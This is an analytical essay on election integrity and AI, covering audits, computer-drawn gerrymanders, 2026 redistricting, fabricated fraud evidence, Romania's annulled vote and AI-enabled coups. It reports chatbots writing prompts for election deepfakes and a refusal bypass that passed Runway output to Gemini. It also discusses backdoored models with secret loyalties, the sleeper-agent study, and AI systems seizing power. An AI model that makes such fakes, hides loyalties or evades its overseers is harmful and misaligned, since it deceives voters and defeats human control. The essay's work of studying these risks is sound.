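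Poor custody is another weakness. If someone can add, remove or swap ballots between the vote and the audit, the audit will confirm whatever is in the box. Officials therefore need to compare the number of ballots with the number of voters, record every seal, and never leave one person alone with the boxes. Insiders are the main danger. In 2021 Tina Peters, a county clerk in Colorado, helped an outsider copy the hard drives of her county's election equipment, and a jury convicted her in 2024. AI is little help to someone trying to get into a locked storeroom, so this attack, unlike many others, remains difficult.

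The most common failure is that the audit isn't required. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and only a handful of states have required them since. Many others check a fixed share of precincts or machines, which may be far too little in a close race and more than enough in a landslide. Some of these checks don't require officials to look further when they find a mismatch, and some finish after certification, when it may be too late to change the winner. A few states don't regularly check results against paper.

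Audits also leave the earlier stages unprotected. If a hacker deletes voters from the registration database and they go home without voting, there will be no ballots from them to audit. Election offices need recent copies of the roll that an intruder can't reach, paper lists at polling places, and enough provisional ballots to use if many voters are missing from the roll. Most states already require such backup plans. Ballot comparison also requires matching each record to its paper ballot, which puts ballot secrecy at risk if the numbering is as careless as Georgia's was.

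A state that already has paper ballots could introduce risk-limiting audits before its next election. Ballot-polling audits need no new voting equipment, although a close race could require a great deal of labor. The law should require the audit to finish before certification. Colorado rolls dice in public to pick the starting number for its random draw, so anyone can repeat the calculation that selects the ballots. This prevents an official from steering the sample toward convenient boxes, but he could still refuse to hold the audit. The official most likely to skip an audit is one who is happy with the result, so losing candidates should be able to ask a court to order one.

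## Turning votes into seats

Even if an audit confirms every ballot, voters can end up with a legislature that most of them voted against, because the rules that turn votes into seats may favor one side. Schedler called this institutional bias, and Mexico's governability clause was an explicit example. The usual American method is gerrymandering, in which the people who draw electoral districts do so to help their own party.

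Mapmakers have used software to gerrymander for decades, and they did so on an unusual scale before the 2026 midterms. There is little evidence that newer kinds of AI, such as LLMs and agents, made much difference.

### Three seats out of five with 40 percent of the vote

Suppose 20 voters support party A and 30 support party B, and together they elect five representatives from five districts of ten voters each. The number of seats each party wins depends on where the district boundaries run.

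| Map | A's supporters in each district | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|
| A's voters spread evenly | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| A's voters concentrated in two places | 8, 8, 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Drawn to favor A | 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 3 |

In the last map, A wins three districts by 6 to 4 and takes a majority of the seats with 40 percent of the vote. The mapmaker has "packed" 18 of B's supporters into two districts that B wins by 9 to 1, and "cracked" the other 12 across the three districts that A wins. With many voters and many districts, a party could in theory win a majority of seats with just over a quarter of the vote, by getting just over half the vote in just over half the districts and almost none elsewhere.

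Such a map is fragile. If two of A's supporters in each of its three districts change their minds, A loses all five seats. Americans call a gerrymander that backfires this way a dummymander.

### How a computer draws a biased map

Mapmakers start with the vote totals that officials published for each precinct in past elections. A program divides each total among the precinct's census blocks, using voter file and census data about the residents, such as their party registration and age. The estimates only have to be right on average, so the program doesn't need to infer any one person's politics.

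The program then combines the blocks into districts and scores the map. A simple score is the number of seats the party can expect to win:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Phi\left(\frac{v_i - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of districts, *v_i* is the party's predicted share of the vote in district *i*, and *σ* is the typical error of the prediction. The normal distribution function *Φ* turns the predicted lead into a chance of winning.

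To search for a better map, the program moves a few precincts across a boundary, checks that the districts are still connected and equal in population, and usually keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, because otherwise it could get stuck on a mediocre map that no small change would improve. The mapmaker can add other limits, such as keeping counties whole. The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) describes districting similarly, as an algorithm whose settings may include helping a particular party.

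The map a program picks depends on the score it maximizes. Suppose a party can aim for either 52 percent of the vote in each of three districts, or 56 percent in two and 44 percent in the third. If predictions are typically off by 4 points, the first plan yields 2.07 expected seats and the second 1.93, so a program that maximizes expected seats picks the first. But in a national swing of 3 points against it, the party would lose all three seats under the first plan and keep two under the second.

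In 2019 Justice Elena Kagan argued that detailed data had made dummymanders unlikely. *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight* (Wang, 2026) quotes her remark that earlier dummymanders rested on "little more than guesses". Detailed data show where a party's voters live, but they are much less useful for predicting how the country will feel about the president two years later.

### How thousands of neutral maps expose a gerrymander

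A lopsided result doesn't prove that anyone rigged the map. In the first map in the table, A wins no seats because its voters are spread evenly. Something similar happens in Massachusetts, where Republicans win about a third of the vote and usually no seats in the US House. The mathematician Moon Duchin and her colleagues found that with the votes cast in some statewide races there, no possible map would have given Republicans a district. *Using Algorithms to Detect Gerrymandering and Improve Legislative Redistricting* (Imai, 2026) explains that comparing states is misleading because each has its own political geography.

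A better comparison is with other maps of the same state. Researchers program a computer to draw thousands of maps, called an ensemble, that obey the state's legal rules without using any information about parties. Then they use the votes from real elections to count how many seats each party would have won under every map, and compare the enacted map with the ensemble. If the enacted map gives one party more seats than almost all the others do, geography and legal rules are unlikely to be the reason.

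Drawing a fair sample is difficult because there are far too many possible maps to list. Texas alone has more than 9,000 precincts to divide among 38 districts. *Recombination* (2019) introduced a widely used method that merges two neighboring districts and links all their precincts into a random network without loops. It then looks for a link that can be cut to leave two connected pieces of equal population, which become the new districts. After thousands of repetitions, the map usually looks nothing like the original.

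Harvard's ALARM project uses another method, sequential Monte Carlo, which builds each map from scratch. This avoids the risk that a program starting from the enacted map stays too close to it and makes a gerrymander look typical. According to Harvard (2022), an elections analyst in New York used the method to draw 10,000 maps, which helped show that the Democratic legislature's plan was an "extreme outlier" that had probably cut the number of Republican seats from eight to four. A court ordered the state to redraw the plan.

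In Ohio, Imai testified about 5,000 simulated maps, none of which was as favorable to Republicans as the enacted one. If neutral mapmaking produced so favorable a map once in 1,000 tries, the chance of drawing 5,000 independent maps without seeing one would be 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1 percent.

The test has limits. *Irreducibility of Recombination Markov Chains in the Triangular Lattice* (2023) notes that nobody had proved that recombination can reach every legal map, although there was no evidence of a problem in real cases. More practically, the results depend on which rules the researchers program. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio*, Herschlag (2026) notes that ALARM made its Ohio ensemble before the state published its first map, so it could not match the nonpartisan policies the legislature later expressed. His own ensemble accounts for those policies, and he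 still concludes that the current map, which Ohio's redistricting commission adopted unanimously in October 2025, appears designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats.

Mapmakers can also run the test themselves before they publish a map. Suppose most neutral maps of a state give a party eight seats and 4 percent give it nine. If courts strike down only maps more extreme than 99 percent of the neutral ones, the party can draw itself nine seats and still pass, so the test limits the bias without removing it.

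### The redistricting fights of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In July 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to do it early, to protect the party's narrow majority in the House. That majority was fair by one measure, since an Associated Press analysis in Sentinel Colorado found that the split of 220 Republican seats to 215 Democratic seats almost exactly matched the parties' shares of the vote.

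Texas redrew its map first, and the new one could give Republicans five more seats. A lower court found that the legislature had probably sorted voters by race, but the Supreme Court allowed the map in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *After Texas ruling, Trump and Republicans head to 2026* (2025). California's voters approved a Democratic map in response. After the *Callais* ruling weakened the Voting Rights Act in April 2026, several Southern states also took up redistricting. PBS reported that some politicians held back, including Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois.

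ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) reports that nine states had new maps for the midterms, and that these could have given Republicans a net gain of up to nine seats if every district had gone as planned. About one potential voter in ten was in a different district from 2024. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats would have to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win a majority, compared with 3.1 points under the old maps.

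Democrats did much better than that, winning at least 257 of the 435 seats. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that forecasters rated nine of the districts Republicans had redrawn in their favor as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic, and that Republicans lost all nine. But those were the redrawn districts they were most likely to lose. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) finds that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, but North Carolina's may have backfired.

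The bias therefore existed but did not decide who controlled the House, though a shift of nearly 2 points could have done so in a closer year. Gerrymandering also makes individual elections less competitive, as Imai told Cameron before the vote. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025), based on 5,000 simulated maps per state, attributes the decline to both the mapmakers and the tendency of the two parties' voters to live in different places.

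### What AI added

Much of what journalists call AI in redistricting is the sampling software described above. Recombination and sequential Monte Carlo follow fixed rules and make random choices. They don't learn from examples, unlike the chatbots trained on internet text that Wang compares the software to.

The best evidence that AI helped draw a map comes from Paul Mitchell, the demographer who drew California's. He told Wang that he drew it himself and that AI helped guide the process. His examples include a program detecting that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than it could, or that it splits 60 cities when most computer-drawn maps split only 34. Ensemble software could make both comparisons. Mitchell finished in three weeks, while the process usually takes up to six months, but he also skipped much of the usual consultation, so the speed doesn't show how much AI helped.

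Florida disclosed even less. Governor Ron DeSantis sent legislators a map meant to add four Republican seats, and they adopted it two days later without knowing exactly who had drawn it. An official refused to explain the process when members of both parties asked. AI might have helped draw the map, but there is no evidence that it did.

Parties already use computers to gerrymander real elections. Some argue that newer AI could contribute significantly, but this has not been observed. A big state party would probably benefit little, since it already has good data, skilled consultants and programs that search millions of maps. AI agents might matter more in city councils and school boards, where a local faction could have an agent write the mapping program, much as Springer's agent did the programming for his attack on ballot secrecy. An LLM could also invent a respectable reason for every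 odd boundary, making it harder for a court to find the real reason.

AI could also help make maps fairer. *Agentmandering* (2025) tests a procedure in which two LLM agents, one for each party, take turns choosing districts from a few candidate maps and fixing them in place. Switching which company's model played which party changed the results only slightly. The procedure limits each side because neither controls the whole map. Human negotiators could follow it too, but legislators with a majority have no reason to agree to it.

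### Ensemble evidence and the Supreme Court

Ensembles have helped overturn maps in state courts, and lawyers can commission them before any election. In November 2025 a Utah judge threw out the legislature's map for violating an anti-gerrymandering law that voters approved in 2018. Wang quotes her finding that the map was "more Republican than over 99% of expected maps drawn without political considerations". Utah voted in 2026 using a map with a Democratic-leaning district around Salt Lake City.

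Federal courts offer much less. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. *Callais* went further by making it harder to win claims under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which bars maps that give racial minorities less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. Plaintiffs show that a fairer map is possible by drawing one. Now they may not use race in drawing it, and it must meet all the state's lawful goals at least as well as the enacted map, including any target for partisan advantage. The Louisiana plaintiffs failed partly because their map would have put a Republican incumbent in a mostly Democratic district.

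This makes an ordinary neutral ensemble nearly useless in federal court. It can show that a map favors Republicans far more than chance would, but the state can answer that it intended that advantage. Plaintiffs have to find a map that favors Republicans just as much and still gives Black voters more opportunity, and such a map may not exist where most Black voters are Democrats.

In the majority opinion, Justice Samuel Alito argued that without this rule, parties would get around *Rucho* by presenting partisan complaints as racial ones. He also thought computers had made the burden reasonable, because a plaintiff can easily find a suitable map if one exists. An ensemble could still help if a state's own criteria yielded many maps with districts where a minority group formed a majority, and the state had no legitimate reason for rejecting them all. In her dissent, Kagan imagines a legislature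 cutting a circular, 90 percent Black district into six slices and attaching each to a mostly white district. Black voters there could never again elect the candidate they wanted. Alito is right that race and party are hard to separate, but his rule lets a legislature defend such a map by saying its motive was partisan.

Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025), three professors at Tulane University, had told the Court in a brief that algorithms could satisfy Section 2, the Constitution and traditional districting rules at once in Louisiana, without giving race too much weight. The obstacle in the end was the majority's further requirement that a plaintiff's map serve the state's political goals, not the technology.

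Challenges to partisan gerrymandering now rely mainly on state law. The Brennan Center counts 45 such cases in this decade's round of redistricting. Their success depends on the judges. Florida's constitution forbids drawing districts to favor a party, but the state's supreme court refused to block the new map before the midterms, according to WFSU's *The Florida Supreme Court keeps new congressional districts in place* (2026). Rulings can also come too late. Ohio's supreme court struck down two congressional maps in 2022, but the second ruling came after the primary, and the state used the second map anyway.

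### Commissions, referendums and proportional representation

An independent commission takes the job of drawing districts away from legislators, who have the most to gain from a biased map. Its members must be independent. Ohio's commission consists of elected officials, and politicians of both parties can agree on a map that keeps their own seats safe. Statistical comparisons suggest that moving the job from a one-party legislature to an independent commission removes a little under one surplus seat in an average state.

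California has such a commission, but its voters set aside the commission's congressional map in 2025 in response to Texas. Their reasoning is hard to fault nationally, since a state that draws fair districts while its rivals gerrymander gives those rivals extra seats in Congress. Michigan Public's *Why some longtime gerrymandering opponents are reconsidering their strategies* (2025) reports that even Common Cause, which brought the *Rucho* case, was reviewing its approach. A federal law requiring commissions in every state would remove the incentive, but President Trump, who started the contest, could veto it.

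Opponents of Missouri's new Republican map used a quicker defense, gathering signatures for a referendum. The state's supreme court held that officials could not use the map again unless voters approved it. The US Supreme Court let that ruling stand in September 2026, so Missouri kept its old districts for the midterms. Referendums don't rely on legislators' good faith, but many states don't allow citizens to force one. Missouri's also caused confusion, because the state had already held its August primary under the new map.

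Proportional representation removes most of the mapmaker's power. If the 50 voters in the example elected all five representatives together, with seats shared according to votes, party A would win two seats wherever its supporters lived. According to the University of St. Gallen, countries adopted such systems, with their larger districts, partly to stop this kind of manipulation. Proportional representation is a long-term remedy in the United States because Congress would first have to change a 1967 law that requires single-member House districts.

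Proportional systems can be biased too. In 2002 Turkey gave seats only to parties that won at least 10 percent of the national vote. Just two did, and the larger one took nearly two-thirds of the seats with 34 percent of the vote.

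## Whether the result is accepted and carried out

Even with fair districts and an honest count, an election doesn't decide who governs if the losing side can set the result aside. The seventh link, irreversibility, can fail through either tutelage, where unelected rulers overrule the winners, or reversal, where the winners never take office or lose it early. Reversal happened in Burma, where the generals lost the 1990 election by a landslide and kept power anyway. In January 1992, Algeria's army stopped a parliamentary election between its two rounds because an Islamist party was about to win.

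An AI system that ministers can neither understand nor replace would amount to a kind of tutelage. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment. AI could contribute to a reversal by fabricating evidence of fraud that officials or judges cite to throw out a result. It could also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. People have already posted AI-made election results, and Romania's Constitutional Court mentioned AI when it annulled a vote in 2024. Nobody has used AI soldiers or officials to seize a government.

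### Fabricated evidence of fraud

Anyone who wants to overturn a result needs a reason that others will accept. In January 2021, 147 Republicans in Congress voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory. According to OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), one of them was Markwayne Mullin, now the homeland security secretary, who cited the "fraud and uncertainty" surrounding the election. Courts had already rejected the fraud claims for lack of evidence. A convincing AI-generated video of someone destroying ballots would give such a legislator evidence to cite, and it would only have to fool people until the vote on certification.

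Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reports that during the 2025 elections, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters about an AI-generated image of fake results that appeared before the polls had closed. If such an image shows one candidate winning and the real count shows the other, people who saw the image first may think the count is fraudulent.

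Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers collected false claims from the social media feeds of people who deny election results, posed as sympathizers, and put the claims to Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. None of the six endorsed any of the conspiracy theories, even when the researchers kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism before presenting the facts. He said this tends to persuade suspicious people better than a blunt correction.

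The chatbots were less reliable on details, and half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Norden doesn't know what chatbots will do if agencies they treat as reliable start publishing false information. The study tested old themes, such as rigged machines and late-night ballot dumps, which journalists and courts have refuted many times. A chatbot would have no such record to draw on for a new accusation on election night, although Norden expects most new accusations to repeat the old themes.

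### How the testers made the fakes

The researchers then asked the chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence for these theories. Most of the chatbots refused. Grok warned that some of the images could cause civil unrest, noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as disallowed, and wrote all 100. In later runs it left out the remark about its rules but still wrote the prompts.

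With those prompts, every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. When asked for a scene of ballot tampering, a tool from the video company Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers gave that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots.

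In October the Brennan Center repeated the image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement only at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two other companies had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

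| Tool | Earlier tests | October retest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes. The slower version insisted on marking a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional, but the fast version removed the mark on request | Drew only cartoons. The slower version refused to make the memo at all |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images without a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
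| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

Google had a policy against this, and *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterms elections* describes additional protections to limit misleading election images. Such limits are hard to design because many of the images aren't false in themselves. A picture of a man putting several envelopes into a drop box might illustrate an article about a state that lets people deliver their relatives' ballots. It becomes a lie only when someone claims it shows a real crime. A realistic government memo has far fewer innocent uses, so requests for one should be easier to refuse.

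Most chatbots also failed when the researchers asked them whether the fakes were real. Some said that pictures they had generated were authentic and attributed them to real events. California's labeling law took effect in August, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found two months later that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels. Gemini was the exception, according to Norden. It read the label if it found one, and otherwise told users that a missing label didn't show whether an image was real.

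The tests show what the tools can do, but not how many voters would see or believe what they produce. By 26 October the company NewsGuard had counted 32 false claims about the midterms, 14 of them about fraud, in 432 places online and on television. It did not establish how many involved AI, and an old photograph with a false caption can serve the same purpose. There appears to be no documented case of officials refusing to certify a result because of an AI-made fake.

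Fakes can still hurt the people who have to certify. Norden said about 30 percent of election officials in the Brennan Center's surveys have faced threats, abuse or harassment because of their work. In December 2020, Donald Trump's lawyers showed Georgia legislators a clip of security footage and claimed it showed two election workers in Atlanta counting hidden suitcases of ballots. The full recording showed normal work with ordinary containers, but threats forced one of the workers, Ruby Freeman, to leave her home. With an image generator, a person can fabricate such evidence from a worker's photograph, without having to find real footage that looks suspicious.

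### How real flaws support false claims

Some claims of fraud start from a fact, such as a flaw in voting machines. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, began investigating voting machines and looked for evidence to support Trump's claims about the 2020 election, according to the Reuters account in ThePrint. Her office's report concluded that the machines may need more protection, such as updated software. The White House delayed the report's release, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *White House delaying release of voting machine security study* (2026). Officials and advisers had urged the administration to start fixing the flaws, according to the Miami Herald. Executives of the security firm that had examined Puerto Rican voting machines told Defense One that they came under political pressure when their findings did not support claims of manipulation.

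In July 2026 Trump gave a televised address about "shocking vulnerabilities" in the election system and released declassified documents. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) found that, according to those same documents, election systems "would be difficult to manipulate". Mullin then claimed without qualification that foreign adversaries could get into voting machines and flip votes. Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking Mullin's claim that foreign adversaries can access voting machines*, concluded that the weaknesses are real, but that other security measures would make a large attack difficult and there is no evidence that foreign adversaries have attempted one. *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026), a Democratic document from Senator Warner's office, gives a reason for this difficulty that the Senate Intelligence Committee had also accepted. Thousands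 of local offices run American elections separately, so an attacker would have to tamper with many of them without anyone noticing.

A security flaw in a voting machine shows that an attack was possible, but it is almost no evidence that one happened. Evidence supports a claim of hacking only if it is more likely to turn up when hacking occurred than when it didn't. The outdated software was on the machines whether or not anyone hacked them, in counties Trump won and in counties he lost. A hand count that differed from the machine totals would be strong evidence, but Georgia's full hand count in 2020 confirmed the machine-counted outcome.

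AI is likely to make this kind of argument more common. If models keep finding flaws faster than election offices can repair them, a losing candidate will always have a real flaw to cite. Keeping flaws secret would be a poor response, because a flaw nobody discusses tends to stay unrepaired. Yet OPB found that many local officials already avoid giving security information to the federal government because they fear it will use the information against them.

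In South Korea, a president used such an argument to defend imposing martial law. In 2023 the country's intelligence service reported after an inspection that hackers could get into the National Election Commission's systems. In December 2024, eight months after his party badly lost a parliamentary election, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the commission's offices as well as to parliament. He later justified this by citing the service's findings, including a password as simple as "12345", though the inspection had not found altered votes.

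### Romania's annulled election

Suspicion of manipulation can also lead people who are trying to protect an election to cancel it. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later the outgoing president published intelligence documents about a TikTok campaign in Georgescu's favor, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election. The runoff was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in it.

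The court referred to undeclared campaign money and to the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". But the published documents contained little about AI that writes text or makes deepfakes. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, influencers who were paid to promote Georgescu, and organizers who gave instructions on Telegram. They also contained the accusation that TikTok had failed to label his videos as political. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI and certainly helped spread the videos, as it does with every popular video. Romania is therefore a case of covert online campaigning, but a poor example of AI subverting an election.

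The documents also did not prove that Russia ran the campaign, though they suggested it did. Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, which ended up helping Georgescu.

Nor did anyone show that the campaign changed who reached the runoff. The third-placed candidate had about 19.2 percent, so Georgescu would have had to lose about 3.8 points, or one in six of his votes, to miss the runoff if none of those votes went to the candidates just behind him. Half as many would have been enough if they had all gone to the third-placed candidate. That is a much larger effect than political advertising usually has, but the usual effects are a poor guide here because he was barely known and 13 candidates split the vote.

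In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, when violations may have affected the outcome, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. Romania then barred Georgescu from the new election. In May 2025 the centrist Nicușor Dan beat another far-right candidate, George Simion, by about seven points. Simion asked the court to annul this result too, citing foreign interference and the December annulment as precedent, but the judges unanimously refused.

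The court's decision is understandable, because secret money violates free demand and a president elected with its help would have been very hard to remove. But canceling the vote gave millions of people a reason to think that courts would overturn results that judges disliked. And if evidence of manipulation is enough to cancel an election, a foreign state could get one canceled by helping the leading candidate in a way the authorities would detect. This has not happened yet. A court could reduce the risk by publishing the evidence and comparing the number of votes the violation might have moved with the candidate's lead. If it couldn't make that comparison, it could let the result stand and leave prosecutors to pursue the people who broke the campaign rules.

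### Why coups have needed so many people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, begins by explaining how a coup works without AI. A few hundred soldiers can occupy a parliament and a television station, but they hold power only if the rest of the army lets them and officials follow their orders. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that most officers want above all to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make success look inevitable.

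All these people can refuse. In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government ordered an assault on the Russian parliament, and the KGB's special forces did not carry it out. In Seoul in 2024, commanders testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building and had not done so. While soldiers hesitated, 190 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, less than three hours after Yoon had declared it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

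Large numbers also make a plot hard to hide. If *n* people must know about it in advance, and each has a chance *p* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a plot, a plot among ten people stays secret about 90 percent of the time, and one among 500 less than 1 percent of the time. Real conspirators choose people they trust and tell most soldiers nothing until the last moment, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty of keeping a plot secret. It still shows how much a plotter would gain by needing fewer people.

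AI could already help coup plotters look as if they had won, for instance with a fake broadcast of generals pledging support. The nearest real case involved only a suspected deepfake. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup that failed within hours. They cited a strange New Year's address by their ailing president, Ali Bongo, which some of his opponents had called a deepfake. Experts found no proof that it was one.

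### The argument that AI removes this check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI much more capable than today's could let one person or a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy.

1. Seizing and keeping power takes the work of soldiers, police, civil servants and ordinary employees, so any of these groups can stop a coup by refusing to work for it.
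2. AI will eventually do these jobs as well as people do, and governments will have strong reasons to use it, since it will be cheaper and faster and their rivals will use it too.
3. Machines have no conscience or family to make them refuse an order. They refuse only if someone has built them to.
4. If the machines obey one person, nobody whose help he needs is left to refuse.

This argument is untested, because no army has replaced enough of its soldiers with machines. It depends most on the third step, since a government could build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues describe three risk factors that would keep this safeguard from being installed or make it fail.

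The most visible threat is an army or civil service of AI systems openly loyal to one leader. A president could order that military robots follow his commands without exception and defend this as the normal chain of command. During a war or a crisis, legislators might not want to delay the robots by debating which orders the robots should refuse.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, might train a model to serve them while appearing to serve its owner. It would behave well in every test and act on its secret loyalty only when the time came. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that part of this is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when told that it was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The danger grows if AI systems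 do most of the work of building their successors, because a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to them with few people watching.

Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. If one company or government office pulled far ahead, its leaders could secretly use AI to do the work of a huge staff of planners, hackers and weapons designers. They could use this advantage to win elections, disable rivals and collect legal powers until nobody could remove them, perhaps without a visible coup.

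### Objections to the argument

Coups have been very rare in rich democracies. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Davidson and his colleagues can reply that these democracies were safe partly because soldiers and officials would not take part in a coup, and that AI would change this. That reply works if refusal is the main protection, but much of the protection would survive if people in rich countries, including potential coup leaders, have too much to lose.

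An army could come to arm machines that obey one man through a series of small steps. It might buy drones that fly themselves, then use software to assign their targets, then cut the units that used to do this work. Others doubt that an army would ever go this far, because generals would lose their own influence and have seen software fail, but no single step would have to look dangerous. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't specify whose judgment counts, and a defense secretary can rewrite it.

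A more convincing objection is that if several companies and countries have AI of similar strength, a plotter's systems would face others that could detect or resist them. Exclusive access is a risk factor because it removes this obstacle. Competition offers less protection against a head of state, who can take control of robots the state already owns, whoever made them. The threat from a company's leaders therefore depends heavily on how far the company is ahead of its rivals, while a president's depends mostly on how much of the army and police he has automated.

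A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems. In the discussion beneath *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader suggested half-seriously that if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked, this would be a sign that people could control AI. The reader also argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take power, since the plotter couldn't also use people to keep them under control. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but leaders who attempt coups are already taking great risks. It also adds to the danger for everyone else, because a failed human coup could leave nobody in control of the AI systems.

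### Making a result hard to throw out

Officials can use paper ballots and risk-limiting audits to rebut a claim that hackers changed the count, because they can show the ballots to anyone who doubts it. To rebut a claim that the wrong people voted, they need other records, showing how many people voted, how many envelopes arrived and who handled them. Election offices should also keep their own complete camera footage of drop boxes and counting rooms. The full recording in Atlanta let investigators clear the two workers. Such footage would be just as useful against a fake video of a crime, since a real crime would appear on the office's recording too. These records are useful even if the loser acts in bad faith, but many people will never look at them.

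Laws that make certification a duty have worked well when local officials have refused to certify results. In 2022, commissioners in Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they obeyed. Later that year a judge had to order supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, to certify the general election, and one of them pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the delay. Georgia's local boards may investigate problems, but a judge ruled in 2024 that they must still certify by the deadline. Claims of fraud then go to the courts, where someone has to prove them. States whose deadlines or penalties are vague could copy these rules before the next election.

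Congress is harder to bind. Since 2022, an objection to a state's electoral votes has needed signatures from a fifth of each chamber, instead of one member from each. In 2021, only eight senators voted to sustain an objection, and this rule would have required 20 to raise one. But the Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections. In 1985, the Democratic majority in the House refused to seat an Indiana Republican whom the state had certified, held its own recount, and seated his opponent, who won the recount by four votes. A majority willing to accept fabricated evidence could do the same, and courts would probably not intervene.

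Courts are good at exposing fakes because they ask where evidence came from. A witness must vouch for a video under oath and answer questions about it, and an LLM can write a thousand affidavits but can't produce real people to stand behind them. But courts can take months to settle a dispute. Allison Riggs won a seat on North Carolina's supreme court by 734 votes in November 2024. Her opponent asked the courts to throw out more than 60,000 ballots, mostly because the state's database lacked an identification number for the voter. A federal judge did not order her certification until May 2025. Her opponent didn't need AI to bring this challenge, but AI agents would make it easy to search a voter roll for such gaps after every close race. Legislators could set short deadlines and bar challenges to ballots from people who followed the rules in force when they voted.

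### Control over military AI

The most direct protection against an AI-enabled coup is to build military systems that obey the law even when their commander orders otherwise. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for such systems and warns of "AI henchmen" that would carry out crimes human subordinates would refuse. A robot designed to follow the law would not fire on a parliament, whoever gave the order. This would restore the check that stopped Yoon, without depending on the courage of individual soldiers.

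It would be hard to build machines that reliably refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers often have to act before a court can rule, and in a real crisis both sides claim to be acting lawfully. A plotter could feed the machines a forged court order or a false report of an attack. Machines that decided for themselves who the rightful president was would also be unelected guardians over elected officials, as Chile's generals were. Machines that could refuse an order but never act against the person who gave it would be safer.

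Different versions of one product can also behave differently, as ChatGPT's did with the fake memo. A plotter would need only one version of a military system to comply. Armies would have to test every version after each update, and outside experts would have to check for secret loyalties, which nobody yet knows how to detect reliably. Law-following military AI is not yet a credible defense, because it hasn't worked against anything close to a coup.

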